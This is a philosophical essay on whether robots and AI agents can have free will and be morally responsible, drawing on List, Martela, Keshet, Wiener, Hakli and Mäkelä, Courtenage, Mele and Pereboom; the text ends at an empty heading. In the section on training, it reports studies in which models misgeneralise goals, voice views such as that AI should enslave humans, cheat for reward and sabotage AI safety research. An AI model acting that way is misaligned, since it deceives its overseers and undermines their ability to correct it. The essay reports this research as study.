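A chess computer is harder to describe without the language of choice than a thermostat is. A rule for playing noughts and crosses could be written out position by position, but no one can do this for chess. In practice, the only way to state the chess program's rule is to say that it takes the move with the highest score, which describes a choice. List concedes in a footnote that if the rule has to mention the program's objective, one might argue that the language of choice remains. If that argument is right, the chess computer may pass his own test.

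The two theories give the following results for some of the machines described so far. The entries for the rescue robot and the language-model agent apply the theories to systems that neither man discusses in this way.

| System | Does it compare consequences (McCarthy)? | Is it clearly best explained as choosing (List)? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Noughts-and-crosses table | No | No |
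| Chess program | Yes | No, though the footnote leaves room for doubt |
| Winfield's rescue robot | Yes | Probably not, since its rule is short |
| Language-model agent | Depends on how it reaches its actions | Possibly |

### Whose explanatory needs?

It is odd for a test of free will to depend on what makes a good explanation. McCarthy mentions superhuman Martians who could predict a chess program's move by following its electronics, while a human player can only rule out the obvious blunders. The Martians could predict the delivery robot's behaviour in the same way, and perhaps the courier's, without needing to refer to beliefs or choices. But whether the courier has free will can't depend on whether her neighbours or the Martians are explaining her behaviour.

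Dennett sometimes defined an agent as anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict by treating it as an agent. List treats agency as a real feature of the system, and the success of explanations that assume agency as evidence for it. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but their explanations don't create gravity.

The reply deals with the Martians but weakens the test. If the need for an explanation in terms of choice is only evidence of free will, the lack of that need doesn't show that a chess program has no free will, just as the lack of a licence doesn't show that someone can't drive. The need for such an explanation can also wrongly suggest free will. Two robots could have the same abilities even if one ran clear, well-documented code and the other ran code that no engineer could follow. Engineers might have to talk about the second robot's beliefs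 and goals because they had no other way to predict it, but bad documentation can't give a robot free will.

The explanations must be meant to indicate something inside the robot. Presumably it has states that track its surroundings and goals that rank outcomes, and both affect what it does. Engineers can test for these by changing one state at a time and watching the behaviour. Once they do, List's account comes much closer to McCarthy's, and the dispute about chess is mainly about how rich these states have to be.

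### Language-model agents

The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela has argued that some AI agents already meet List's three conditions for free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, his 2025 study applied the conditions to two agents that run on large language models. One is Voyager, which plays the building game Minecraft. It uses a language model to propose its next task and write a program for it, and it keeps the programs that work. The other is Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. Martela concluded that both have goals, make real choices and control what they do.

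The Debrief quotes Martela as saying that people need to assume free will in the latest agents if they want to understand and predict them. He considered only two, Voyager and a fictional drone, but thought the approach would apply broadly. Voyager is the better evidence, because a fictional drone can show what would meet the conditions for free will but not that any real machine meets them. "It made a furnace because it wanted iron tools" is a more useful explanation than a list of billions of multiplications. But an engineer might predict Voyager without going down to the multiplications, using its instructions, its list of stored programs and the kind of text its model tends to produce. Martela's case requires the explanation in terms of choice to be more useful than this one too.

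He calls what these agents have "functional" free will, as opposed to the physical kind. List broadly agrees with the argument but dislikes the label because it suggests a lesser form. He thinks there is only one kind of free will, and that it belongs to agents, not to their physical parts. List also thinks that having to wait for a prompt does not rule out free will. An agent that acts only when instructed may resemble a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

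In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the system then usually draws one at random. If a robot's model gives "stop" a probability of 70 per cent, "slow down" 20 per cent and "carry on" 10 per cent, the robot will carry on in about one run out of ten. It would be absurd to say that the robot exercised free will in that run, because only the random draw differed.

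This is a good argument against finding free will in the draw, but engineers can remove the draw. If the system always takes the most probable option, the robot stops every time, and it is no better or worse a candidate for free will than before. Any choosing has to happen in the calculation that made "stop" the most probable option. Keshet denies that any choosing happens there either, even in models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one. He thinks these models select by likelihood, consistency or someone else's scoring rule, and never recognise a reason as a reason.

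Keshet's main argument is that a model's states are not about anything for the model itself. A thermometer that reads 22 degrees in a room at 18 has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken in the way a person is who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard. Keshet argues that the model is like the thermometer because its training relates words only to other words, and that models that also take in pictures still rely heavily on text. Moral responsibility also requires an agent to regard its actions as its own and answer for them, which he thinks these models can't do.

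Calling a language model's process "statistical selection" doesn't show that the model doesn't think, any more than calling thought "the firing of neurons" shows that people don't. Levinstein and Herrmann, whom List quotes, write that whether a model has belief-like states is "largely an empirical matter". List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found single units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. This is evidence that the models represent these facts, but not that they aim to represent them accurately.

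A robot is also better placed than a text-only model to connect its symbols to the world. If it misjudges how far it will turn, the next measurement exposes the error and an adaptive robot corrects its own estimate, whereas someone else has to notice when a thermometer is wrong. The robot with the virus also had a simple way of attributing actions to itself, since it checked whether its attack had come from its own intention. Neither ability will be enough for someone who thinks meaning requires consciousness, but both answer the complaint that nothing in the machine connects its symbols to the world.

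### Would unpredictability help?

Some writers look for a machine's free will in unpredictable behaviour. List cites Krausová and Hazan's 2013 paper on creating free will in AI as an example. He replies that people are often predictable because they act for reasons. For example, he dislikes alcohol, so his friends know he will order something else in a restaurant, but the order is still his choice.

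Adding chance to a robot can reduce its control. If engineers made the delivery robot ignore one pedestrian in every hundred at random, it would be less predictable and worse at doing what it was trying to do. Chance is more useful earlier, when an agent is producing options. In 2012 the physicist Hans Briegel described an artificial agent whose memory is a network of fragments of experience. When it perceives something, it moves through the network at random, sometimes combining fragments into episodes that never happened, until it reaches an action. Rewards make some paths more likely than others. Briegel credited the agent with a primitive form of creativity and freedom because it is not tied to a fixed response. That freedom comes from its ability to try out possibilities before it acts. Random steps help it find those possibilities, but a systematic search would too.

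In a contest, an agent may have good reason to act at random. A robot playing rock, paper, scissors should be unpredictable. If it works this out, it has chosen to be unpredictable, but it has not chosen rock over paper on any particular throw. McCarthy left such cases out of his theory.

Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, consider a robot in a fully deterministic world. Many processors in its memory compete to put an idea on a small stage. The stage broadcasts the winning idea to all of them at once, which in their model makes it a conscious thought. Asked for a chess move, the robot broadcasts that it has several options, then what might follow from each, and finally its decision. This takes time, and until the calculation ends, the robot doesn't know what it will do, only that it will do whatever it judges best. Blum and Blum think this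 knowledge of its options produces the feeling of free will, which the engineer Seth Lloyd had attributed to unpredictability.

Blum and Blum conclude that the robot has no free will but can rightly believe that it does. This is nearly a contradiction, because they define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has, and a robot that believed it had that ability would be wrong. But the robot can rightly believe that it has options, that it can evaluate them, and that the decision will come from its own evaluation. Blum and Blum call acting on this the "exercise of free will". McCarthy would simply have called it free will, except that he didn't require the robot to be conscious of it.

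Blum and Blum also describe how such a robot could lose its autonomy. An outside operator could add a processor whose messages have infinite weight. Those messages would win every competition, and the robot would seize up when it tried to do something forbidden. A threat of pain or death would not have this effect, because the robot could still weigh it against other considerations. The operator's processor works much like the safety veto on a pavement robot. If Blum and Blum are right, an absolute veto removes autonomy over the actions it forbids but leaves the robot free to choose among the rest.

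### What libertarians and sceptics deny

Libertarians about free will would reject McCarthy's theory and the attempts to find alternative possibilities in a deterministic program. They would say greedy John wasn't free, because with everything exactly as it was, he could only have taken the $2 million. Their view rules out free will for a robot that runs a deterministic program in a deterministic world. It doesn't rule it out for every robot, because engineers can buy a chip that produces random numbers from quantum events and connect it to the robot's decisions.

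Most libertarians would reply that a random chip is not enough, because an undetermined event has to be the agent's own doing and not just something that happens to it. The philosopher Robert Kane, for example, looks for such events in moments when a person is torn between two motives and makes an effort to follow each. The survey robot with a patient and an impatient evaluator could have quantum noise at the point where the two are nearly balanced. If that is still not enough, libertarians have to explain what the courier's brain adds to the noise in her neurons. Some say that a person is a special kind of cause, over and above the events in her brain. That would distinguish her from a robot only if there were also a reason to think that no machine could be such a cause.

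Free-will sceptics deny that people have free will, not only robots. In an interview with Nautilus, Christian List says these sceptics take free will to require agency, alternative possibilities or causal control, and then deny that people have it. If the laws of physics leave no room for any of these in a brain, they leave none in a processor either. Sceptics who argue from cases of secret manipulation give designers a special role, but they aim to show that ordinary people are no freer than those who are manipulated.

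List replies to the sceptics that the law and the social sciences explain people as agents who choose, and could hardly do without that assumption. The interviewer for Nautilus objects that needing an assumption doesn't by itself show that it is true. The same objection applies to Martela's claim about the latest AI agents. If the sceptics are right, people and robots both lack free will, and neither better engineering nor human birth would provide it.

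Some writers give reasons for denying free will to robots in particular. Farnsworth excludes robots because they don't build and maintain themselves, and Keshet because their symbols mean nothing to them. Others do so because they think robots lack consciousness. List holds that free will and consciousness are separate, though many people seem to disagree. In List's view, a system might choose and control its actions without feeling anything, or have experiences without controlling anything.

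### When people credit robots with free will

List finds a broadly negative answer in Astobiza's (2024) surveys of whether the public believes AI systems have free will. Other studies suggest why people answer this way. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari, 2026) reports Shepherd's (2015) finding that people credit a robot with free will only if they assume it is conscious. Work by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall adds that emotions such as guilt, pride and regret link consciousness to free will. People appear to reason that a conscious robot could feel these emotions, and that a robot that could feel them could be free. If so, they would be much less inclined to credit free will to a robot that was conscious of colours and sounds but could not feel regret.

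These findings are evidence about what people mean by free will. List presents his definition as common sense, but it leaves out consciousness, so the findings count against any claim that it fully captures the ordinary idea. They can't show whether a particular robot is conscious, or whether people are right to make consciousness a requirement. People may treat regret as a sign that an agent understands what it did and will act differently next time. If so, a robot that did both without feeling anything might deserve more credit than people give it.

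The findings also show how companies could influence public judgement. If people are more likely to attribute free will to a robot when they think it can feel guilty, a delivery company could give its robots a remorseful voice. After a collision, people might then shift some of the blame from the company to the robot, even though the voice had no effect on how the robot chose its speed.

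## The objection that machines lack control because they are designed

People who aren't moved by a robot's remorseful voice often say it's because somebody programmed the robot to sound sorry. They could say the same of anything a robot does. On this view, a machine only does what people have told it to do, so whatever control it seems to have belongs to those people.

### Doing only what people order

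The best-known early statement of this objection comes from the mathematician Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she added *Notes by the Translator* to her translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In one note, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warns against exaggerating the engine's powers. She writes that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

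The objection could mean that machines never produce anything new, or that people control everything machines do. Most of the early replies addressed novelty.

Turing (1950) points out that Lovelace could judge only by the evidence she had. He adds that if a machine that thinks for itself is possible, the Analytical Engine could have imitated it, given enough memory and speed. He answers the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what a teacher taught them. He also rejects the complaint that machines never take anyone by surprise, because they often surprise him, usually when he has been careless in working out what they will do. He thinks people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

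Turing had also written a small program for the computer at Manchester. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another number within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. But the program had no preferred result and corrected nothing, so it had no control over its replies, even if nobody who used it could predict them.

A designer has less control over a machine that surprises her, because she can't steer behavior she can't foresee or observe. But one party can lose control without another gaining it. If someone pushes a boulder down a hill and it bounces in an unexpected direction, neither the person nor the boulder then controls where it goes.

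### A program that beats its author

In his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", W. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, thought it could. According to a commentary on Ashby (1956), producing possible moves is easy and choosing good ones is hard, so a machine that does the choosing can show more intelligence than the person who built it.

Suppose a designer who plays chess badly generates 1,024 strategies at random and has the machine run a knockout tournament between them. After ten rounds, one strategy is left. She could not have picked it out herself, and it may well beat her. Her only contribution to the choice was the rule that winners advance, but that rule also determined what the machine selected for.

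By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played checkers, or draughts. He reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program started with the rules, "a sense of direction", and an incomplete list of features of a position that might matter. Samuel did not specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

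The learning works roughly as follows, using invented figures. The program scores a position by adding 10 times its lead in pieces to 1 times its lead in available moves. If it is one piece ahead but has three fewer available moves than its opponent, the position scores 10 − 3 = 7, so the program chooses moves that lead to it. After losing many such games, the program raises the second weight from 1 to 4, a value that nobody chose for it. The same position now scores 10 − 12 = −2, and the program avoids it.

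Norbert Wiener was alarmed by such programs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that they show originality in both strategy and tactics, and that they escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. He meant control by feedback. A person who can switch off a machine still can't control it if she learns too late that she should. In his example, a factory's program maximises bottle production, and the owner goes bankrupt before he finds out that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The team steering a Mars rover by radio also had to deal with a delay, but the delay Wiener described comes from the slowness of human understanding.

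Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. He says that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. According to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), Samuel's program regularly beat him by 1964, but he attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed. He still disagreed with Wiener in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), where he called an earlier essay of Wiener's level-headed, in contrast to some of Wiener's later papers, including the one from 1960.

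The two men were partly talking about different things. Wiener was right that Samuel did not control the program's moves, since Samuel could not have worked out most of them, but Samuel was also right that the program's goal would still be to win, however much it learned. His claim about subsidiary intentions is less convincing. When the program set a trap for one of his pieces, Samuel was its opponent and was trying to avoid the trap, so if the trap was anyone's plan, it was the program's.

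Machines can surprise their designers, which answers the claim about novelty but only part of the claim about control. Designers may not choose a machine's moves or even its strategy, but they do seem to choose the purpose of both.

### Ann and Beth

Hakli and Mäkelä turn this remaining claim into an argument that better engineering could not answer. They suppose that a robot has every capacity that moral agents need, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt the best supported ones. They claim that such a robot might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities and values. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they restate the argument and add that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible as members of a team with people either. A delivery company could not then assign its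 robot any of the blame for a broken bus shelter.

Hakli and Mäkelä begin with the premise that an agent must have some autonomy to be morally responsible. They hold the historical view of autonomy, on which it depends on the agent's past as well as its capacity to assess and change its own goals. Few people would object to the premise if autonomy were only that capacity, but someone who thinks that responding to reasons is enough for responsibility would reject it on the historical reading.

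They support the historical view with a case from Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but she values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to install the same values in Beth and erase any that compete with them. Neither woman knows about this. Beth now loves long days in the office, and when she reflects on her new life, she approves of it exactly as Ann approves of hers.

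Mele says Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. The two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, so the difference must come from how they got their values.

The verdict on Beth is hard to resist, but partly because the dean destroyed values she already had, without asking her. A new robot has lost nothing of the kind. We can also condemn what the dean did without deciding that Beth no longer governs herself. Suppose that twenty years later she has had many chances to reconsider, has taken several of them seriously, and still neglects her students for her research. It isn't obvious that she could put all the blame on the dean.

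Mele answers the point about loss by imagining a devil who creates an agent with certain values it can't get rid of, along with reasons for identifying with them. The devil hasn't bypassed the agent's control over its own mind, because the agent had none when he made it, but Mele still thinks it reasonable to say that the agent was compelled to have those values. He extends this to agents whose values someone engineers after they come into existence but before they can control their own mental lives. Hakli and Mäkelä think this fits robots exactly.

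It does fit them, but people are likely to have less firm reactions to the devil's creature than to Beth. Beth's friends could explain what the dean took from her, but the creature could complain only that it started out as something in particular, which is true of everyone.

### Values that an agent can't shed

Mele's account of compulsion makes the next premise more precise. A pro-attitude is practically unsheddable if the agent's own psychology prevents the agent from voluntarily doing anything that would enable it to eliminate or greatly weaken the attitude. An agent has a pro-attitude authentically only if the agent wasn't compelled to have it or arranged the compulsion itself. A smoker who pays a hypnotist for a permanent disgust at tobacco would still count as having that disgust authentically.

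Being unsheddable can't be enough for compulsion. Ann may be as incapable as Beth of giving up her love of philosophy, since their minds now work the same way, but hers grew out of her own choices. So it also matters whether the attitude arose through the agent's control over its own mind. Here is how the cases compare:

| Pro-attitude | Did it arise through the agent's own control? | Can the agent shed it? | Did someone install it? |
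|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's love of philosophy | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| Beth's love of philosophy | No | No | Yes |
| The values of the devil's creature | No | No | Yes |
| A person's aversion to pain | No | No | No |
| A robot's programmed goal | No | No, according to Hakli and Mäkelä | Yes |

A person's aversion to pain differs from the robot's goal only in that no agent put it there. But Hakli and Mäkelä, following Mele, say that the source of a compulsion need not be an agent, so this difference should not matter. If a robot is compelled to have its goal, people appear to be compelled to have some of theirs.

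Hakli and Mäkelä expected the objection that people are programmed too. It was familiar by 1964, when, according to Burck, the artificial-intelligence researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that a man's genes program him at birth. Hakli and Mäkelä agree that genes and upbringing may determine people's characters. But they think that only certain kinds of outside determination undermine autonomy, and that a robot is necessarily subject to one of them because somebody has to engineer it.

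Defenders of the objection then need to say what is special about engineering. They have just said that compulsion needs no agent, so they can't simply point out that another agent engineers the machine for its own purposes. Birth, like engineering, leaves a being with values that it cannot shed and never had a chance to assess, so such values don't set engineering apart either.

A defender might answer that human drives can be shed. Some monks and nuns report that sexual desire fades after years of practice, and some people overcome a fear of heights. But a hunger striker still feels hungry, and few people could make themselves indifferent to severe pain. Many people also have attachments they could not even want to lose. If someone offered a mother a pill that would end her love for her child, her love would prevent her from taking it. Her love is therefore practically unsheddable by Mele's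 definition, but hardly anyone thinks this makes her less responsible for how she treats the child.

The bicycle courier may be in the same position when she brakes. Perhaps she has been unable to bear the thought of hurting a child for as long as she can remember, and could not get rid of that feeling if she tried. If compelled values removed responsibility, the most deeply decent people would deserve the least credit for their decency.

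A more promising defence is that compelled values make up only part of a person's motives. Hakli and Mäkelä say that responsibility is undermined for actions "rooted in" compelled pro-attitudes, and a person's actions have other roots too. The courier brakes partly because she once read about a crash and decided to ride differently. But that decision can itself be traced back to drives and early training that she had no say in. If it is fair to trace actions back this far, doing so undermines her responsibility as well as the robot's. Otherwise, values a robot later forms through its own reflection may be authentic, even though the values it started with weren't.

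The remaining option is to treat the last column as relevant after all, and say that a person acquires values differently when another agent has chosen them. Many people feel this way. But this option would mean giving up Mele's claim that compulsion doesn't require an agent, and it would need support from cases such as a person whom someone designed as a zygote.

### Is a reward function a value?

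Hakli and Mäkelä also have to show that every robot, including one that learns, has an underlying compelled value. They argue that a robot without any pro-attitudes would do nothing, not even learn, so engineers have to program in at least one. Their example is the reward function in reinforcement learning, a rule that scores outcomes. An engineer might score a completed delivery at +10, each minute of lateness at −1 and a collision at −100. Hakli and Mäkelä describe the reward function as a pro-attitude that guides everything the robot learns and that the robot seems unable to shed.

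Even if a robot must begin with some goal, it doesn't follow that there is any one goal it can never lose. For example, a robot might begin with a desire for its trainer's praise. The trainer praises accurate reports, and the robot comes to value accuracy. It later finds that it gets more praise for reports that flatter the trainer. Because its desire for praise makes its reports less accurate, the robot weakens that desire until it is gone. It needed the desire to get started, but no longer has it. Children who first tidy up for praise sometimes change in a similar way.

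Defenders of the objection could rightly reply that engineers wrote whatever controls how the robot's values change, but a rule for changing values need not be a value. People's brains also change by rules that people did not choose, such as those for strengthening connections between nerve cells, and nobody regards those rules as something people want.

The example of a reward function has a further problem. Turing described teaching a machine with reward signals, which make it more likely to repeat whatever led up to them, and punishment signals, which make it less likely to do so. He noted that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine. They also do not presuppose that the machine wants rewards. The signal changes the machine, as exercise changes a muscle, and the machine may end up pursuing something other than reward.

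In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the program only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they later moved the coin, the program usually ran past it, skilfully avoiding the obstacles, and went to the far right. If the trained program had a goal, it was to reach the right-hand end, which nobody had programmed it to do.

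This counts against Hakli and Mäkelä by their own method. They call the reward function a pro-attitude on the basis of the intentional stance, Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. But anyone who attributed a desire for the coin to the program would have predicted its behaviour wrongly once the coin moved. Attributing a desire to go right gives the better prediction.

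The premise holds for some robots. A robot uses its reward function as a goal if it calculates the expected reward of each action while operating and picks the action with the highest. A robot that keeps learning from the same scores after it leaves the factory might do so too. But many trained systems never use their reward function again after training. For them, it is more like the treats used to train a dog than anything the dog now cares about.

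Hakli and Mäkelä's defenders could make the argument without the reward function. The program that ran to the right didn't arrange to have that tendency, and it can't shed it. Whatever values a trained system ends up with come from a process that other people started before the system could assess anything. This is a good repair, but the compelled value is now one that nobody intended. The robot is then in much the same position as a person who picked up an irrational fear by accident in infancy.

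### Characters that nobody designed

In Hakli and Mäkelä's summary, robots can't be morally responsible because other agents design and program their character. This description was fairly accurate for robots with hand-written rules, but it is less accurate for systems that get most of their behaviour from training.

Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He divided the making of an adult mind into its initial state, its education and its other experience. He also pointed out that if a teacher uses only rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. Someone who gives a machine a thousand of them has answered at most a thousand yes-or-no questions about how it should behave. Everything else about the machine comes from its initial state and whatever else it happened to encounter.

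In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training examples. They further trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing computer code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Yet when the team asked a small set of selected questions on unrelated subjects, the model gave alarming answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The model also did not change in this way when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class.

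Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks in which it could get the reward by cheating. When it learned to cheat, it also began to do worse things that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging research on AI safety. When the team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour became much less common. So two models could earn the same rewards for the same behaviour and end up with noticeably different characters.

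In both cases, developers did not intend the original result and could not have predicted it from the behavior they chose to reward or the examples they chose to show the model. They had to train the model to find out. To that extent, it is misleading to say that designers determine what a machine will value.

However, these results do not show that the models controlled their own characters. The model trained on insecure code didn't choose its new attitudes or, as far as anyone knows, reflect on whether to keep them. Its developers lost some control over it, and nobody gained that control, as with the boulder. A defender of Hakli and Mäkelä could say that an accident in training undermines autonomy as much as a plan does, because Mele's account never required a planner.

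The results also count against the view that robots would escape the objection if their designers simply decided less about them. On that view, careless designers would produce freer machines, but a robot that became malicious through a mistake in its training seems no more self-governing than one that became helpful as planned. What a robot can do about its character afterwards seems to matter more than how closely that character matches what its designers wanted.

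### Design as hidden manipulation

*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) makes a different argument, comparing the design of a machine to covert manipulation of a person. Courtenage doesn't base his case on machines' inability to experience things, and points out that people blame and punish companies even though companies feel nothing. An intelligent machine also seems at first to pass the tests that a company passes, because it can choose between actions, aim at results and use some concept of harm.

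But Courtenage distinguishes between limiting what someone can do and influencing how she chooses. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly blocks everything Y might do except actions that hurt Z. Y can still ruin Z's reputation or empty his bank account, and if she does one of these because she wants to, she may be to blame. Now suppose X instead tampers with Y's mind so that she can't conceive of doing anything except harming Z. She is physically as free as before, but she isn't responsible, because the choice came from X.

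In what Robert Kane called covert nonconstraining control, the victim does exactly what she wants, but someone else has secretly arranged what she wants. Courtenage argues that design does the same to a machine. People build machines for a purpose and need assurance that the machines will achieve it. A design can provide that assurance only by shaping what the machine wants and how it chooses. A facial-recognition system built to pick out liars can't decide to add a category for faces it likes, or stop work because it disagrees with the method. The machine is also unaware of its design, just as the victim is unaware of the manipulator.

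This last comparison is weak because engineers can tell a robot about its design. A robot that runs on a language model could read its own specification and a history of its training. If Beth learned what the dean had done, she could at least start to ask which of her values she wanted to keep. Knowledge would help the robot only if it could act on what it read, but then the inability to respond, rather than the secrecy, makes design look like manipulation.

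Designers also can't be as sure of how their systems will behave as Courtenage supposes. The developers who trained a model to write insecure code could not deduce from their design how it would talk about human beings. Engineers test trained systems so heavily because they can't predict the systems' behavior from the design alone.

### Why companies escape

If being designed excuses machines, it ought to excuse companies too, since they also have founders, purposes and written rules. Courtenage avoids this result by saying that manipulation excuses only when it is total. A company consists of people, and its will depends partly on theirs. Its directors can rewrite its articles of association, or adopt an environmental policy because they personally believe in it, whatever the founders intended. A machine's users, supervisors and developers can change its design, but the machine doesn't consist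 of them, so their free will doesn't become part of its own.

Hakli and Mäkelä draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Building on Mäkelä's earlier work, they argue that it is unfair to hold a group itself responsible, because its members decide its purposes and carry out its actions. In this respect a robot is a better candidate for responsibility than a company, because at some point it begins to act without continuous human control, whereas a group always remains under its members' control.

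The two arguments can't both be right as they stand. If a company has people in it, there is somebody to blame, but that doesn't show that the company is to blame too. Suppose a firm replaces its nine directors one by one with programs that follow the same policies. On Courtenage's account, the firm can be responsible as long as some person still has a say in its will. Once the last person leaves, the firm is permanently excused, even if its next decision is the same one it would have made the day before.

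Courtenage could accept this and reasonably reply that something important did change that day, since nobody in the firm could any longer question its aims from outside its design. But the ability to question an aim then becomes what matters, and he needs a separate argument that no machine could have it.

### Changing one's own design

Courtenage does offer such an argument. A machine may alter its own program, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection, but it chooses the alterations by standards that came from its original design. It can't judge itself independently of the manipulation, so changing the design only extends the manipulation. He rejects the appeal to randomness for a similar reason. A person who decides by rolling a die is responsible because she chose to use it, whereas a machine uses its random numbers because it was designed to.

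Courtenage's point about randomness is sound, but his argument about self-modification would apply to people as well. The soldier's son who became a peace activist in Hakli and Mäkelä's story did not step outside his upbringing either. He judged his father's values by his own unease at killing, and he hadn't chosen to be the sort of person who feels such unease. People take this to be how a person changes his mind. If the son could free himself from some of what he had inherited by using the rest, a robot might free itself from part of its design by using another part. Courtenage could reply that the son had no designer, but the son's tyrannical father played a fairly similar role.

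### How weak a design would have to be

Courtenage concedes that a design might be so general that it no longer amounts to manipulation. He imagines a robot that has the goal of making people happy by being happy itself. Its designers give it only a general definition of happiness and leave it to learn the rest from the people around it. He thinks there may be a threshold below which a designer's influence is weak enough for the robot to be responsible. He compares this to the philosopher Michael Garnett's proposal that people can live freely under the influence of parents and teachers, provided that it isn't too strong. Courtenage doesn't say where the threshold lies or how to measure it.

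Courtenage's main example shows how difficult that would be. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, the robot Klara is a companion to a sick girl. Klara comes to believe that a construction machine is making the girl ill, and that she can destroy it only by giving up some of the fluid that keeps her working. Courtenage holds that Klara isn't responsible for her decisions, because her reasons come directly or indirectly from her design. Her concern for the girl presumably does come from her design, but her makers are unlikely to have given her the theory about the machine or settled how much of herself she should risk in acting on it. It is unclear whether her design is weak because "care for this child" is so general, or strong because that goal governs everything she does.

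The concession turns a difference in kind into one of degree. If a machine is still responsible when its design constrains it weakly enough, then other machines are excused because their designs constrain them too much, not because they were designed.

But how much designers specify is probably the wrong measure of that room. Suppose one company sells a delivery robot with 500 pages of detailed values, including how to pass a wheelchair and when a late meal justifies a detour. The robot can revise or drop any of them if it finds a good enough reason, and over the years it drops quite a few. Another company gives its robot a single vague value, "be useful", which the robot can interpret in many ways but can never question. The second design is much weaker in Courtenage's sense, since it determines far less of what the robot will do. Yet if both robots learned that their work was harming people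 on their route, only the first could give up being useful as a goal.

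## What thought experiments about designed people show

If being designed takes away a robot's control over its own actions, it should do the same to a designed person. Philosophers have imagined several such people, mostly to find out whether anyone can be responsible if determinism is true, rather than to learn about robots.

### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele, who devised the case of Ann and Beth, published the best-known example in 2006. In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she can work out which arrangement of atoms in a zygote, or fertilised egg, will lead to it. She assembles that zygote inside a woman called Mary and never intervenes again. Thirty years later, Mary's son, Ernie, thinks carefully about what to do, judges one action best and does it, which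 brings about the event. Mele doesn't specify the action, so suppose Ernie steals a wallet.

The dean's brainwashers erased values that Beth already had, but nobody did this to Ernie. He is mentally healthy, reasons well and regularly exercises self-control. If he has any values he can't shed, they play no part in his motive for the theft. Mele built the case so that Ernie meets a demanding set of compatibilist conditions for acting freely.

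Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), quotes the argument that Mele draws from this story. In outline it runs:

1. Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything, because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, Ernie's zygote came about in a way that doesn't differ significantly from how any normal zygote comes about in such a universe.
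3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele doesn't accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise. If the argument is sound and determinism is true, the courier is no more responsible for braking than Ernie is for the theft.

Diana resembles the engineer who foresees every rock her rover will meet. Dennett points out that the past can't control anyone because it receives no feedback, but this doesn't answer Diana's case, since she gets what she wants without feedback.

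### Professor Plum, four times

Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion in smaller steps, using four cases about a man named Plum. In the first, neuroscientists alter Plum's brain with radio-like technology. In all four, Plum kills White for selfish reasons, though he can generally let moral reasons guide him.

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason |
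| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life |
| 3 | The people who raised him encouraged his selfishness |
| 4 | He grew up normally, in a deterministic universe |

The argument then runs:

1. In Case 1, Plum isn't responsible for the killing.
2. No case differs from the next in a way that matters for responsibility.
3. So Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either.
4. The best explanation for this is that, in all four cases, causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision.
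5. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for what they do.

Pereboom uses "responsible" to mean deserving blame simply for having knowingly done wrong. He supports the second premise by pointing out that it would be arbitrary to excuse Plum if he was programmed a few seconds before the killing but blame him if he was programmed forty years before.

Case 2 is the closest to engineering. Gudmunsen (2023) observes in *Artificial Moral Agency* that Diana is practically all-knowing, whereas Pereboom's neuroscientists have specialised knowledge and can make mistakes, much like robot designers.

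### Blaming the designed agent

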